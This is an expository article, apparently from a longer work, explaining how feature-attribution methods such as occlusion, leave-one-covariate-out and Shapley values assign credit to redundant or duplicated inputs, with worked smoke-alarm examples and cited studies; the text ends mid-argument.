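# How attribution methods divide credit among redundant or duplicated inputs

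## What does it mean for inputs to carry the same information?

Feature attribution methods measure how much each input to a model contributed to the model's output, giving each input a number called its attribution score. A model is any rule, usually learned from data, that turns inputs into an output. For example, a lender's model turns the fields of an application form into a risk estimate, and a language model turns the passages in a prompt into an answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the scores as a vector that distributes credit, or blame, for a prediction among the inputs.

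People who work with these scores often divide each one by the sum of all scores to get its share of the total, expressed as a percentage. In *Conditional spatial classification of expert-confirmed interictal epileptiform discharge epochs*, Plabon, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to sort epileptic discharges in brain recordings by where on the scalp they appear, and gave some of the classifiers two heart-signal channels as well. Using this calculation, they reported that the heart channels contributed 15.79% and 15.12%. They warn that these percentages are not effect sizes, and their accuracy results support this. The two channels have a combined share of about 31%, but the classifier that used them reached 93.25% accuracy, compared with 88.89% for the best classifier without them.

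Expressing attribution as percentages implies that each input has its own share of the credit. This works well enough when each input provides different information. It becomes a problem when two inputs provide the same information, and attribution methods then start to give very different numbers for the same model.

### A smoke alarm with two sensors

Two smoke sensors in a room are wired to one alarm, which sounds if either detects smoke. Suppose both detect smoke and the alarm sounds. How much did each sensor contribute?

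To answer, one has to know what would have happened with some of the sensors missing. Write v(S) for what the model achieves or outputs when only the inputs in the set S are available. This v is the value function. For the alarm, let 1 stand for sounding and 0 for silence:

v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 1, v({1, 2}) = 1.

The value of the empty set is zero by convention. Many models output something even with no inputs, such as an average prediction. For these models, we subtract this baseline from every value.

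Many methods start from a function like this. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fits 26 existing methods into one framework with three choices: how to remove an input, which behaviour of the model to examine, and how to summarise the values of v as one number per input. The last choice is hard to avoid because d inputs have 2^d subsets, which is usually too many values to read.

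The building block for most of these summaries is the marginal contribution, the rise in v when one input joins a given set of others:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

Sensor 2's marginal contribution depends on which sensors are already present. It is 1 when sensor 2 joins the empty set, because the alarm starts to sound, and 0 when it joins sensor 1, because the alarm is already sounding.

Two simple scores each measure an input's marginal contribution to one fixed set of other inputs. The solo score of input i is v({i}), its marginal contribution to the empty set. The removal score, also called occlusion, ablation or leave-one-out, is v(N) − v(N \ {i}), the fall in v when i is removed from the full set of inputs N. Both scores need roughly one evaluation of v per input. Each sensor has a solo score of 1 and a removal score of 0.

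Both calculations are correct, and they give 1 and 0 because the sensors duplicate each other, so removing one changes nothing while the other remains. The two scores agree when inputs simply add up. If two taps fill a tub at 3 and 5 litres a minute, their solo scores and removal scores are both 3 and 5, and their shares of the credit are three eighths and five eighths. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) treats such additive cases as the simple exception. When inputs need each other, the solo score is the lower one. If the alarm sounds only when both sensors detect smoke, each sensor has a solo score of 0 and a removal score of 1.

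If any one of k sensors can set off the alarm, v(S) is 1 for every set S that contains at least one sensor. Each sensor therefore has a marginal contribution of 1 to the empty set and 0 to every nonempty set of the other sensors. With ten sensors, any nine of them form 512 possible sets, and the tenth adds nothing to 511 of those.

### Copies in the data and alternatives in the model

An input is redundant if it adds nothing once certain other inputs are known. As *MinShap* (2026) points out, an input may contribute substantially to a prediction and still be redundant, because other inputs already contain its information.

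The two smoke sensors are redundant for two reasons. They are copies in the data, because they hang in the same room and their readings always agree. They are also alternatives in the model, because the alarm needs only one of them. Either kind of redundancy can occur without the other.

Suppose an electrician connects the alarm to sensor 1 alone. The readings still agree, and anyone who knows one of them knows the other. But cut the wire to sensor 1 and the alarm is dead, however loudly sensor 2 might have reported smoke. These are copies without being alternatives. (Whether v({2}) is then 0 or 1 depends on how the value function fills in the missing reading of sensor 1.)

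Two inputs can be alternatives without being copies of each other. For example, a burglar alarm might sound if the front door or the back window is open. The door and window open independently, so you can't infer the state of one from the other. But on a night when both are open, either would have been enough to set off the alarm.

Harder, Salge and Polani (2012) name the two cases in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*. They call redundancy already present in the inputs "source redundancy", and redundancy that comes only from how the inputs produce the output "mechanistic redundancy". Their example of mechanistic redundancy uses two independent fair coin flips, coded 0 and 1, with an output of 1 only if both flips are 1. If either flip is 0, the output must be 0, so the flips carry overlapping information about the output even though they are independent. By their measure, 0.311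 of the 0.811 bits that the flips together carry about the output are redundant. The burglar alarm follows the same rule with 0 and 1 swapped.

Not everyone accepts this. Earlier work held that independent inputs cannot carry redundant information, and a 2026 review, *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, attributes the dispute to disagreement over which properties a measure of redundancy should have. If relabelling the variables must leave redundancy unchanged, mechanistic redundancy cannot be measured, because different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities up to a relabelling. Harder and colleagues did not rigorously define their two terms, and in some mixed cases, such as the sum of two dice that tend to agree, they saw no clear way to separate the two kinds of redundancy. For attribution, two rougher checks help considerably: whether the inputs' values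 agree across the data, and whether either input alone is enough to preserve the model's output.

Exact copies are less common than near copies, which almost always agree. Suppose that there are 100 fires, and that sensor 1 misses one and sensor 2 misses a different one. Let v(S) be the fraction of fires for which the alarm sounds using only the sensors in S. Then v({1}) and v({2}) are 0.99 and v({1, 2}) is 1, so each sensor has a solo score of 0.99 and a removal score of 0.01. The removal score is no longer zero, but it measures only the one fire that the other sensor missed.

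### One output or the whole model, the model or the world

The first version of the alarm concerned a single moment, and the version with 100 fires concerned a record of performance. Attribution methods divide along the same line. Some take v(S) to be the model's output for one particular case. Others take it to be accuracy over a whole dataset, which Covert and colleagues write as a reduction in expected error:

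v(S) = (expected error of the average prediction) − (expected error when the model has only the inputs in S).

Whether a score covers one output or many matters a great deal when either of two inputs is enough to produce the output. Suppose a burglar alarm sounds whenever the door or the window is open. In 100 nights, the door is open on 10, the window on 10, and both on 1, as independence predicts, so the alarm sounds on 19 nights. On the one night with both open, the door and the window each have a removal score of 0. But if v(S) is the fraction of the 19 nights on which the alarm still sounds, the door's removal score is 9/19, or about 0.47, and its solo score is 10/19, or about 0.53. These scores are close because the two inputs overlap on only one night. If the inputs were exact copies, their removal scores would be 0 over all the nights as well, because they would always agree. A removal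 score of 0 for one output therefore does not show whether two inputs are copies or each just happened to be sufficient in that case.

Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, distinguish between using scores to explain a model and using them to explain the part of the world that the data describe. A customer refused credit wants to know how the lender's model handled one application, and an engineer checking for bugs wants to know what the model relies on in general. A patient with a suspicious scan cares less about the model than about where the tumour is. A scientist who trains a model to predict a disease from gene activity likewise wants to learn about the disease.

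These aims can require different scores for copies. If two genes always rise and fall together, Catav and colleagues argue, the scientist should regard them as equally important, since they hold the same information about the disease. An engineer whose model uses only one of the genes should not score them equally. In the case of the alarm wired to sensor 1 alone, sensor 2 is just as good a guide to whether there is smoke but plays no part in making the alarm sound. *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) similarly distinguishes importance in the process that generated the data from importance in a particular fitted model, and both from causal importance, which concerns how the outcome would have changed had an input been different. Much of the disagreement about how to score copies is about which kind of importance the score should measure.

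### Where redundant inputs come from

Some inputs are redundant because they measure the same thing, such as two thermometers in a room or, less obviously, proteins triggered by the same biological mechanism. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have almost the same colour. Data cleaning can also add redundancy. Plabon and colleagues repaired faulty scalp channels by interpolating them from adjacent channels, so the rebuilt channels contain no information that the others lack.

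Analysts also create copies when they engineer new columns from old ones. The first release of *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a dataset for monitoring water quality, gave its classifiers 28 inputs, of which 20 were altered versions of just four sensor columns. The alterations added noise, rescaled the values at random, warped the time axis, cut out a slice or shuffled segments. Not all of these are true copies, since a shuffled column describes a different moment from the row it sits in. As a set, though, they were almost entirely redundant, since the classifier's score (macro-F1, where 1 is perfect) fell only from 0.996 to 0.987 without them. They had a much larger effect on the attribution shares. The original temperature column held about 27% of the total attribution, while the group total for temperature, which is the sum over the original and its five altered versions, was 50.1%. The original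 column's share was therefore just over half of the group total.

In text, inputs usually carry the same information because writers repeat themselves. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) checked questions about long documents from a benchmark that marks where each answer appears. One question was what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The benchmark marked a chart on page 7, but the figure, 92%, also appears in the text of page 7 and in a chart and a sentence on page 34. They counted a passage as a strict copy only if it gave the same value for the same thing. A passage that said "about a third" instead of 33% was a loose copy, and two passages that established a fact only when read together did not count as copies.

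By the strict standard, 19.5% of the questions in the main sample had a copy outside the marked location. In a second benchmark, which supplies each question with a list of retrieved passages and images, 28% of questions had an unmarked item that alone supplied a required fact. Copies were most common in financial reports, where 14 of 26 questions (54%) had one, compared with 4% for tutorial slides. A language model made these annotations, and two human reviewers who rechecked 60 questions found that its errors were mostly missed copies, so the real rates are probably higher.

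Yuan and colleagues explain that when several passages in a document state the same fact, masking one of them tests whether that passage is necessary for the answer. Masking all of them tests whether the answer depends on the fact. Neither test identifies which passage the model used.

### Two sensors, one alarm, no agreed shares

Each of the two smoke sensors has a solo score of 1 and a removal score of 0. The total to be divided between them is v({1, 2}) = 1.

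| Score | Each sensor | Sum for two sensors | Sum for k sensors (k ≥ 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo score | 1 | 2 | k |
| Removal score | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total to be divided | – | 1 | 1 |

If the scores are treated as shares of the credit for what the alarm did, the solo scores add up to 200% and the removal scores add up to zero. Adding sensors raises the solo total, which reaches 1,000% with ten, while the removal total stays at zero. Shares that add up to 100% require another rule, such as the Shapley value, which averages an input's marginal contributions over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

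## Why does removing one input at a time make copies look unimportant?

Removing either smoke sensor leaves the other connected, so each has a removal score of zero. The same can happen to copies in any model, depending on what replaces the removed input and whether anyone retrains the model afterwards.

Occlusion is the simplest way to compute removal scores. It replaces one input at a time with a filler, such as a zero, an average value or a grey patch, and leaves the others unchanged. The input's score is how far the model's output falls from its value on the complete input. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied this to image classifiers by moving a grey square over a photograph, to find out whether the classifier was recognising the object or relying on its surroundings.

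If any one of k sensors can set off the alarm, disconnecting one sensor changes nothing, and neither does disconnecting k − 1 of them. The alarm goes silent, and v falls by 1, only when all k are disconnected.

Suppose an engineer testing ten sensors forgets to reconnect each one before disconnecting the next. The first nine still score 0, and the tenth scores 1. These scores add up to the total, but all the credit goes to the sensor disconnected last.

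### The "1 OR 1" example

By 2010, researchers had two general methods for explaining a model's individual predictions. Both changed one input at a time and compared the model's prediction with its average prediction over other values of that input. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) argued that these methods can give badly wrong explanations when a model contains a disjunction (an "or") or any other form of redundancy.

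The expression 1 OR 1 equals 1, and someone who knows Boolean logic can still work that out when either value is hidden. Hiding one value at a time therefore makes both seem irrelevant. But nothing else in the expression could have made the answer 1, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko reject the conclusion as incorrect. One of the two methods they criticised was Kononenko's own earlier work with Robnik-Šikonja. That method is included in the R package *Explanation of Predictions for Classification and Regression Models*, whose documentation warns that the method "might miss explanations expressed redundantly in the model".

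Štrumbelj and Kononenko address this by looking at every subset of the inputs. If each value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance that the expression equals 1 is 3/4 when both values are hidden, and 1 when either is known. After subtracting the baseline of 3/4, v({1}), v({2}) and v({1, 2}) are all 1/4, which is the same pattern as in the two-sensor alarm, with smaller values. v({1}) and v({2}) add up to 1/2, which is 1/4 more than v({1, 2}). Štrumbelj and Kononenko treat the excess as a negative interaction between the inputs and subtract half of it from each score, leaving 1/8 each. They prove that scores calculated this way always equal the Shapley values. Because there are usually too many subsets to check, they estimate the scores by sampling.

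### Refitting the model without the input

*Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) proposed leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) to measure how much worse a regression model's predictions would be if one input, or covariate, had never been collected. LOCO fits a model to all the inputs, then removes one and fits the model again. The score is the increase in prediction error on new data. Every input needs its own refit, which can be a problem when there are many inputs and the model is slow to train, as *xplainfi* (2026) points out in describing an R package for importance scores.

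For a linear model we can work out the score exactly. Suppose that

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + noise,

where X₁ and X₂ are standardised (each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1) and have correlation r. The best linear prediction of X₁ from X₂ is rX₂. Call the remainder e, so that X₁ = rX₂ + e. The variance of e is 1 − r². Substituting this into the model gives

Y = (β₂ + rβ₁)X₂ + β₁e + noise.

A model refitted without X₁ can put a weight of β₂ + rβ₁ on X₂, which recovers everything except β₁e. Its mean squared error therefore rises by the variance of β₁e:

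LOCO(X₁) = β₁²(1 − r²).

Verdinelli and Wasserman give the version for any number of inputs, which is the squared coefficient times the part of the input's variance that the other inputs cannot predict. If both coefficients are 1, the two-input formula gives these values:

| Correlation r | Weight on the remaining input after refitting | LOCO score of each input | Rise in error if both are removed |
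|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.02 | 3.98 |

As the inputs become more alike, each one's score falls towards zero, while the drop in performance from removing both grows. At r = 0.9 the two scores add up to 0.38, a tenth of that drop. At r = 0.99 they add up to about a hundredth of it.

The formula for X₁ does not contain β₂, so the only input that affects Y can lose most of its score because of a near copy. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) includes a simulation with the rule Y = 5X₁ + noise and a second input that correlates with X₁ but has no effect on Y. The formula gives X₁ a LOCO score of 25 if the two inputs are uncorrelated and 4.75 if their correlation is 0.9.

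An input can also score zero without having a close copy. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent with equal variance, and a third column is their sum. The third column's correlation with each of the others is only about 0.71, but any two of the columns determine the third, so all three have a LOCO score of zero.

### When the model stays the same

Occlusion leaves the model unchanged, so even exact copies can have large removal scores. For example, if a model averages two thermometer readings, ½x₁ + ½x₂, and both are 20 degrees, replacing either reading with 0 lowers the output from 20 to 10. Each thermometer therefore has a removal score of 10, and the two scores add up to the full output of 20.

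Refitting would bring these scores down to zero, because a model with only one thermometer would learn to give it a weight of 1 and would output 20. The scores would also be zero if we kept the old model and replaced the missing reading with the value predicted from the other thermometer, again 20. The smoke alarm's scores are zero without either step, because one sensor is enough to set it off.

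Some researchers hold that scores with and without refitting are not comparable, since scores without refitting describe a single model and scores with refitting describe how training reacts to a missing input. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) partly disagree in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*. They prove that, for the best possible predictor and squared error, refitting without an input measures the same quantity as filling in its value from the other inputs. For copies, the score depends on whether the replacement value takes the surviving copy into account.

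In *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025) compared the two approaches on correlated inputs. They removed an input's information by shuffling its column, so that each row received a value from some other row. In one version, they shuffled the column in the test data and left the model unchanged. In the other, they shuffled it in the training data and refitted the model. In both versions, an input's importance score is the square root of the rise in error.

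They simulated datasets with 3 to 12 inputs and 20 to 2,000 rows, generating 100 pairs of training and test sets for each setting. A parameter Δ, from 0 to 0.99, controlled how much the inputs had in common. With three inputs, coefficients of 1 and Δ = 0.5, any two inputs have a correlation of 0.83. For this case, their formulas give a score with refitting of 0.60, down from 1 for independent inputs. The score without refitting is 1.73, up from 1.41, but only because raising Δ in their setup also raises the variance of the inputs, and it would not change if the inputs were standardised.

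Linear regressions matched these formulas closely. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, followed the same trends less exactly. Their scores with refitting were lower than the formula predicts when the inputs had little in common and higher when they had a lot in common, so near copies lost less of their score than they would in a linear model.

### Combinations the model has never seen

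Blanking or shuffling one copy also creates cases in which the copies disagree. If a model is trained on two thermometers in the same room, its training examples never include one at 20 degrees and the other at 0, so they give little guidance on what it should output there. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a dataset that records sex and pregnancy, where shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

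In a linear model this does little harm, since the output still changes by the coefficient times the change in the input, but more flexible models can behave differently. Hooker and Mentch simulated data with ten inputs, five with a coefficient of 1 and the others with coefficients from 0 to 1.5. They trained random forests and small neural networks on 2,000 rows, shuffled one input at a time without retraining, and ranked the inputs by the rise in error. They repeated this 50 times.

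With independent inputs, the rankings followed the coefficients. When the first two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, both kinds of model ranked them above the other three inputs with a coefficient of 1, and often above an input with a coefficient of 1.2. But when Hooker and Mentch retrained the models without each input in turn, the two correlated inputs lost importance as their correlation rose. Near copies can therefore rank above or below inputs with the same coefficient, depending on how inputs are removed.

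A smaller experiment helps explain the high scores. Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on 200 points where only x₁ affected the outcome, but x₂ had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. The data contained almost no points with a high x₁ and a low x₂. In that region, each tree predicts the average outcome of some distant group of points, and whether that average is high or low depends on which input the tree happened to split on. Changing x₂ alone therefore changes the forest's prediction, although x₂ has no effect on the outcome.

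Borgonovo and colleagues avoid most of these impossible cases by transforming every input to follow a bell curve, then shuffling only the part of one input that the others cannot predict. In their example of two inputs with a correlation of 0.95, the shuffled points stay within the cloud of real data. But they note that the resulting score covers only the information unique to that input. Near copies have little unique information, so they score low again even though the replacement values are realistic.

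Images have a similar problem. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) examines models that use ultrasound video to estimate how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Replacing part of a frame with zeros leaves a black patch, and the model may react to the patch itself, regardless of what it replaced. This can make the removal score too high or too low.

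### Removing copies together

The same ultrasound study blanked out the heart's ventricle in two ways, first in only the two frames that experts had annotated and then throughout the clip. The two tests led to opposite conclusions about whether the model uses the ventricle. The first test left the ventricle visible in the rest of the clip, so it measured only whether the model needs to see the ventricle in those two frames.

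Parts inside a model can also be redundant. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) examines a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, performing a sorting task. Disabling certain components one at a time changed accuracy by only 3.1% on average, but disabling them all at once reduced it by 43.8%.

Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable check they know of is to remove inputs in pairs and refit the model. This works for two copies, but if there are ten, removing any two of them leaves eight, so the analyst would have to remove all ten together. A dataset with 50 inputs has 1,225 pairs but about 10 billion groups of ten, so in practice the analyst has to know roughly which inputs belong together before starting.

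*Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables* (Gammell, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem when the groups of redundant inputs are unknown. Encryption hardware can reveal its secret key through its power consumption, and engineers want to know when this happens. Often many moments reveal the same information, so hiding any one of them from a trained classifier barely affects its guess.

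Researchers built an artificial dataset around a secret bit and D random bits. For each random bit, the data contained two noisy measurements, one of the bit itself and one of the bit after it was flipped whenever the secret was 1. Neither measurement alone reveals anything about the secret, but comparing the two does. Each measurement therefore has a solo score of zero, and when D is large its removal score is also close to zero, because so many other pairs reveal the secret.

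The dataset also included one measurement unrelated to the secret. For each method, Gammell and colleagues counted how many of the revealing measurements scored no higher than this one. Earlier methods based on trained neural networks, including single-input occlusion, succeeded when D was small and failed as it grew. Gammell and colleagues' own method hides many random measurements at once while training a classifier, and gradually hides more often those whose absence hurts the classifier most. It worked with up to 64 times as many pairs as the best earlier neural-network method could handle.

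### Could we do without this one input?

Removal scores correctly measure how much an input adds to the ones already available. If a clinic already has one blood test and a second test nearly always agrees with it, the second adds little, however well it predicts disease by itself. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) recommends this kind of score for deciding which additional data to collect.

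Their simulations also show that removal scores are better than solo scores at separating inputs that affect the outcome from those that merely correlate with it. Some of their inputs came in redundant pairs, with the average of the two affecting the outcome. Others were proxies, which correlated with an influential input but had no effect themselves. In their linear setting with a correlation of 0.9, the formulas give a proxy a solo score of 0.81 and a removal score of 0. Each member of a redundant pair has a removal score of only about 0.05, since its coefficient is ½ and ¼ × 0.19 = 0.0475, while the pair as a whole has a removal score of 0.95. Each member's score is small but not zero, so in principle it still distinguishes that input from a proxy.

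Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested how well this works with limited data, using six kinds of model, correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.9, 200 or 1,000 rows, and 10 or 50 inputs. They selected the inputs with the highest LOCO scores, taking as many as truly affected the outcome. The average selection score, where 1 is perfect, was about 0.94 to 0.99 for the linear rule and a similar rule with a threshold. When inputs mattered only in combination, it fell to between 0.79 and 0.83 for five of the models and to about 0.37 for the sixth, a form of linear regression that cannot represent such combinations.

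Reyero Lobo and colleagues go further and require this zero. Under their "minimal axiom", an input's importance is zero exactly when it provides no information about the outcome beyond what the other inputs provide. In their house-price example, the number of rooms and the floor area carry overlapping information. Someone interested in what each adds may want to lower both scores, while someone who only wants useful predictors may not. Their argument assumes that no input is an exact function of the others, so it doesn't cover exact copies, where the zeros are most misleading. They suggest first filtering out repeats or choosing one representative of each group.

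Verdinelli and Wasserman also accept that a LOCO score of zero is technically correct for a perfect copy, but they expect some readers to conclude that the prediction does not depend on that input. Leave-one-out scores obscured an overlap between inputs in *ModelLens* (2026), a system for finding a suitable AI model for a task. It uses the names and descriptions of the candidate models, each of which contributes substantially by itself but adds less once the other is present.

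Discarding several inputs at once because each has a removal score of 0 is riskier than discarding one. For example, disconnecting smoke sensor 1 raises the removal score of sensor 2 from 0 to 1. Anyone using removal scores to discard inputs therefore has to recompute the scores after each removal.

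## Why does the Shapley value divide credit equally between copies?

If an engineer disconnects ten duplicate smoke sensors one at a time without reconnecting any, the last one gets all the credit. A different sensor would get it if it were disconnected last. The Shapley value averages each sensor's credit over every possible order, so all ten get equal shares.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of cooperation among the players. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) describes it as the amount each player can expect to add to a group that forms at random. In attribution, the inputs are the players and v(N) is the amount to divide.

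### Averaging over every order

Start with no inputs and add them one at a time until all n are available. In each order, an input's score is its marginal contribution at the moment it arrives. Its Shapley value, written φᵢ for input i, is the average of these scores over all n! orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum over all orders of [v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)],

where Pᵢ is the set of inputs that arrive before i.

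Two smoke sensors can arrive in two orders. Whichever sensor arrives first contributes 1, and the other contributes 0. Each sensor is first in one of the two orders, so its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over the orders, is 1/2. With k sensors, only the first to arrive contributes, and each sensor is first in 1/k of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/k.

Many orders put the same set S before input i, so we can group them. There are |S|! ways to arrange the inputs before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, which gives the usual formula:

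φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. The weights matter a great deal for copies. With ten sensors, a plain average over the 512 sets of the other nine would give the tenth a score of only 1/512, because it adds nothing except to the empty set. The formula gives the empty set a weight of 9!/10!, or 1/10, because a tenth of the orders start with that sensor.

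With two inputs, the formula has only two terms:

φ₁ = ½ v({1}) + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

With two inputs, an input's Shapley value is the average of its solo score and its removal score. This also holds for near copies. The two sensors that each missed a different fire had solo scores of 0.99 and removal scores of 0.01, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

In the linear model with two inputs, coefficients of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, each input reduces the squared error by 3.61 alone and by 0.19 when the other is already available. Each input's Shapley value is the average of these, 1.9, which is half of the 3.8 that the pair achieves together. As the correlation rises towards 1, the Shapley values rise towards 2, while the removal scores (0.19 here) fall to zero.

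The scores from any single order add up to v(N), because each contribution starts from the value that the previous one reached. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove that Shapley values estimated from a sample of orders also add up to v(N). One of its weather forecasting models takes 14 measurements for each of 24 hours, so an exact calculation would cover 2^336 sets of inputs.

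A correct total doesn't guarantee equal scores for copies. Zhao and colleagues sample each order together with its reverse, which gives exact Shapley values if inputs interact only in pairs. Ten smoke sensors interact in larger groups, so one order and its reverse would give 1/2 each to the first and last sensors and 0 to the other eight. It would take many more orders to bring all ten scores close to 1/10.

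### Two axioms force the equal split

Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, list four properties that a rule for dividing credit should have:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: if two inputs make the same contribution to every set of the others, they get the same score.
- Dummy: an input that never contributes anything gets zero.
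- Additivity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each input's score is the sum of its scores under the two.

Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule satisfies all four axioms. Some lists have only three, because Shapley's original efficiency axiom also covered inputs that contribute nothing. In the version given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, if the inputs outside a set T never affect v, the scores of the inputs in T must add up to v(T).

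For the smoke alarm, the first two axioms, efficiency and symmetry, are enough to force an equal split. Any two sensors add the same amount to any set of the other sensors, so by symmetry all k sensors have the same score. By efficiency the scores add up to 1, so each must be 1/k, whether or not the rule averages over orders. A rule must drop efficiency to give every copy full credit, as Catav and colleagues' measure does, or drop symmetry to favour one copy, as "asymmetric" Shapley values do.

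Symmetry depends only on v, so two inputs can get equal scores even if the model gives them very different weights. Owen and Prieur's example is the function

f = 1,000,000 x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1,000,000 x₂.

The first term is a trillion times the second, so almost all of the output comes from x₁. But anyone who knows x₂ can work out x₁ and therefore the output. Owen and Prieur define v(S) as the part of the output's variance that the inputs in S can predict. Either input alone predicts all of it, so the two have equal Shapley values. They prove that this is true of any two inputs that determine each other, and they consider it reasonable because f can be written as a function of either input alone.

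The equal split depends on using a conditional value function, which fills in missing inputs with values that are likely given the known ones. An interventional value function fills them in without regard to the known ones, so v can change depending on which copy is known, and the copies can then receive different scores.

*Shapley value-based approaches to explain the robustness of classifiers in machine learning* (2022) copied a column called "variance" and measured how much each column contributed to a classifier's accuracy. The copy and the original contributed the same amount.

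When copies split credit equally, a score based on Shapley values can be high for a dataset that adds no information. *The Data Differentiator Framework (DDF)* (2026) proposes a score for how much a new dataset adds to the data already available. It divides the average size of the new columns' Shapley values by the highest value of any column, old or new. The framework assumes that a column duplicating existing information will have a Shapley value near zero, which can happen if the model ignores the copy. But if the new dataset's only column is an exact copy of the most important old one, and the two split their credit equally, they may still be tied for the highest value. The new dataset then scores about 1, the maximum.

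*Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) makes the same point about whole AI models. If two models always give the same responses, and a system that uses either one scores 1, each has a Shapley value of 1/2, although the operator could switch one off and lose nothing. The paper concludes that the Shapley value is suited to sharing rewards but not to finding redundant models. In a simulation with a dominant model, its clone and a niche specialist, the clone had a high Shapley value and the specialist a low one, although the specialist was the hardest to replace.

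A Shapley value of 1/2 is in fact compatible with very different relationships between two inputs:

| How the two inputs combine | Solo score of each | Removal score of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Each supplies a separate half | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Redundant inputs that are not copies usually have unequal scores. *MinShap* gives the example of a chain in which X₁ is random, X₂ is X₁ plus noise, X₃ is X₂ plus more noise, and the outcome Y is X₃ plus more noise again. X₁ and each noise term have variance 1, so X₁ can predict 1 unit of Y's variance, X₂ can predict 2, and X₃ can predict 3. Once X₃ is available, the other two add nothing, so their removal scores are zero.

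All three inputs can predict the first unit of variance, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets 1/3 of it. Only X₂ and X₃ can predict the second unit, so they get 1/2 each. X₃ alone can predict the third and gets all of it. By additivity, the Shapley values are 1/3 for X₁, 5/6 for X₂ and 11/6 for X₃.

### What a copy does to the other inputs

Adding a copy can also change the scores of inputs that have no copies. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows this for a dataset with two inputs, A and B, and a third, C, that is an exact copy of B. The paper uses a conditional value function, so knowing B, C or both gives the same value. Here v(A) means v({A}) and v(AB) means v({A, B}).

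Without C, A arrives first in half of the orders and after B in the other half:

φ(A) = ½ v(A) + ½ [v(AB) − v(B)].

With C there are six orders. A is first in two of them, and in the other four it arrives after B, C or both:

φ(A) = ⅓ v(A) + ⅔ [v(AB) − v(B)].

B is also first in two orders. In a third, A arrives first and B second. In the remaining three, C arrives before B, which then adds nothing. C has the same score as B by symmetry:

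φ(B) = φ(C) = ⅓ v(B) + ⅙ [v(AB) − v(A)].

The effect on A depends on how A and B combine:

| v(A) and v(B) | v(AB) | Scores of A, B without C | Scores of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 each | 12 | 6, 6 | 6, 3, 3 |
| 6 each | 8 | 4, 4 | 3.33, 2.33, 2.33 |
| 2 each | 8 | 4, 4 | 4.67, 1.67, 1.67 |

In the first row, the values of A and B add up. A contributes 6 whenever it arrives, so adding the copy, C, doesn't change A's score. In the second row, A and B overlap, so A contributes 6 if it arrives first but only 2 if B or C is already there. Adding C makes the smaller contribution more common, which lowers A's score. In the third row, A and B are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. A contributes 2 if it arrives first and 6 if it arrives later, so adding C raises its score. In general, adding C changes A's score by a sixth of v(AB) − v(A) − v(B).

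In all three cases, A and B are tied until C is added, and then A is ahead. Adding a copy can also reverse a ranking. If v(A) is 5, v(B) is 7 and v(AB) is 12, B leads A by 7 to 5. When C, a copy of B, is added, A still has 5, but B and C have 3.5 each, so A now ranks above B.

Shapley's 1967 paper gives an extreme example of inputs that need each other. Each trader owns either a left or a right glove. A pair is worth $1, and a single glove is worth nothing. With one left glove and one right glove, each owner gets 50 cents. With one left glove and several right gloves, the left glove's owner completes a pair in every arrival order except those where he comes first. The owner of a right glove gets credit only in orders where he arrives second, right after the left glove's owner.

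| Right gloves | Left glove's owner | Each right glove's owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 2 | $0.67 | $0.17 |
| 3 | $0.75 | $0.08 |
| 4 | $0.80 | $0.05 |

The right gloves are copies of each other, and each added one raises the left glove's score. Shapley notes that surplus right gloves would have a price of zero in a perfectly competitive market, so his rule gives their owners more than the market would.

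Kumar and colleagues go on to ask which inputs should be on the list at all. Suppose a model f uses A, B and C. Because C always equals B, we can define a second model that takes only A and B and uses B's value in both places:

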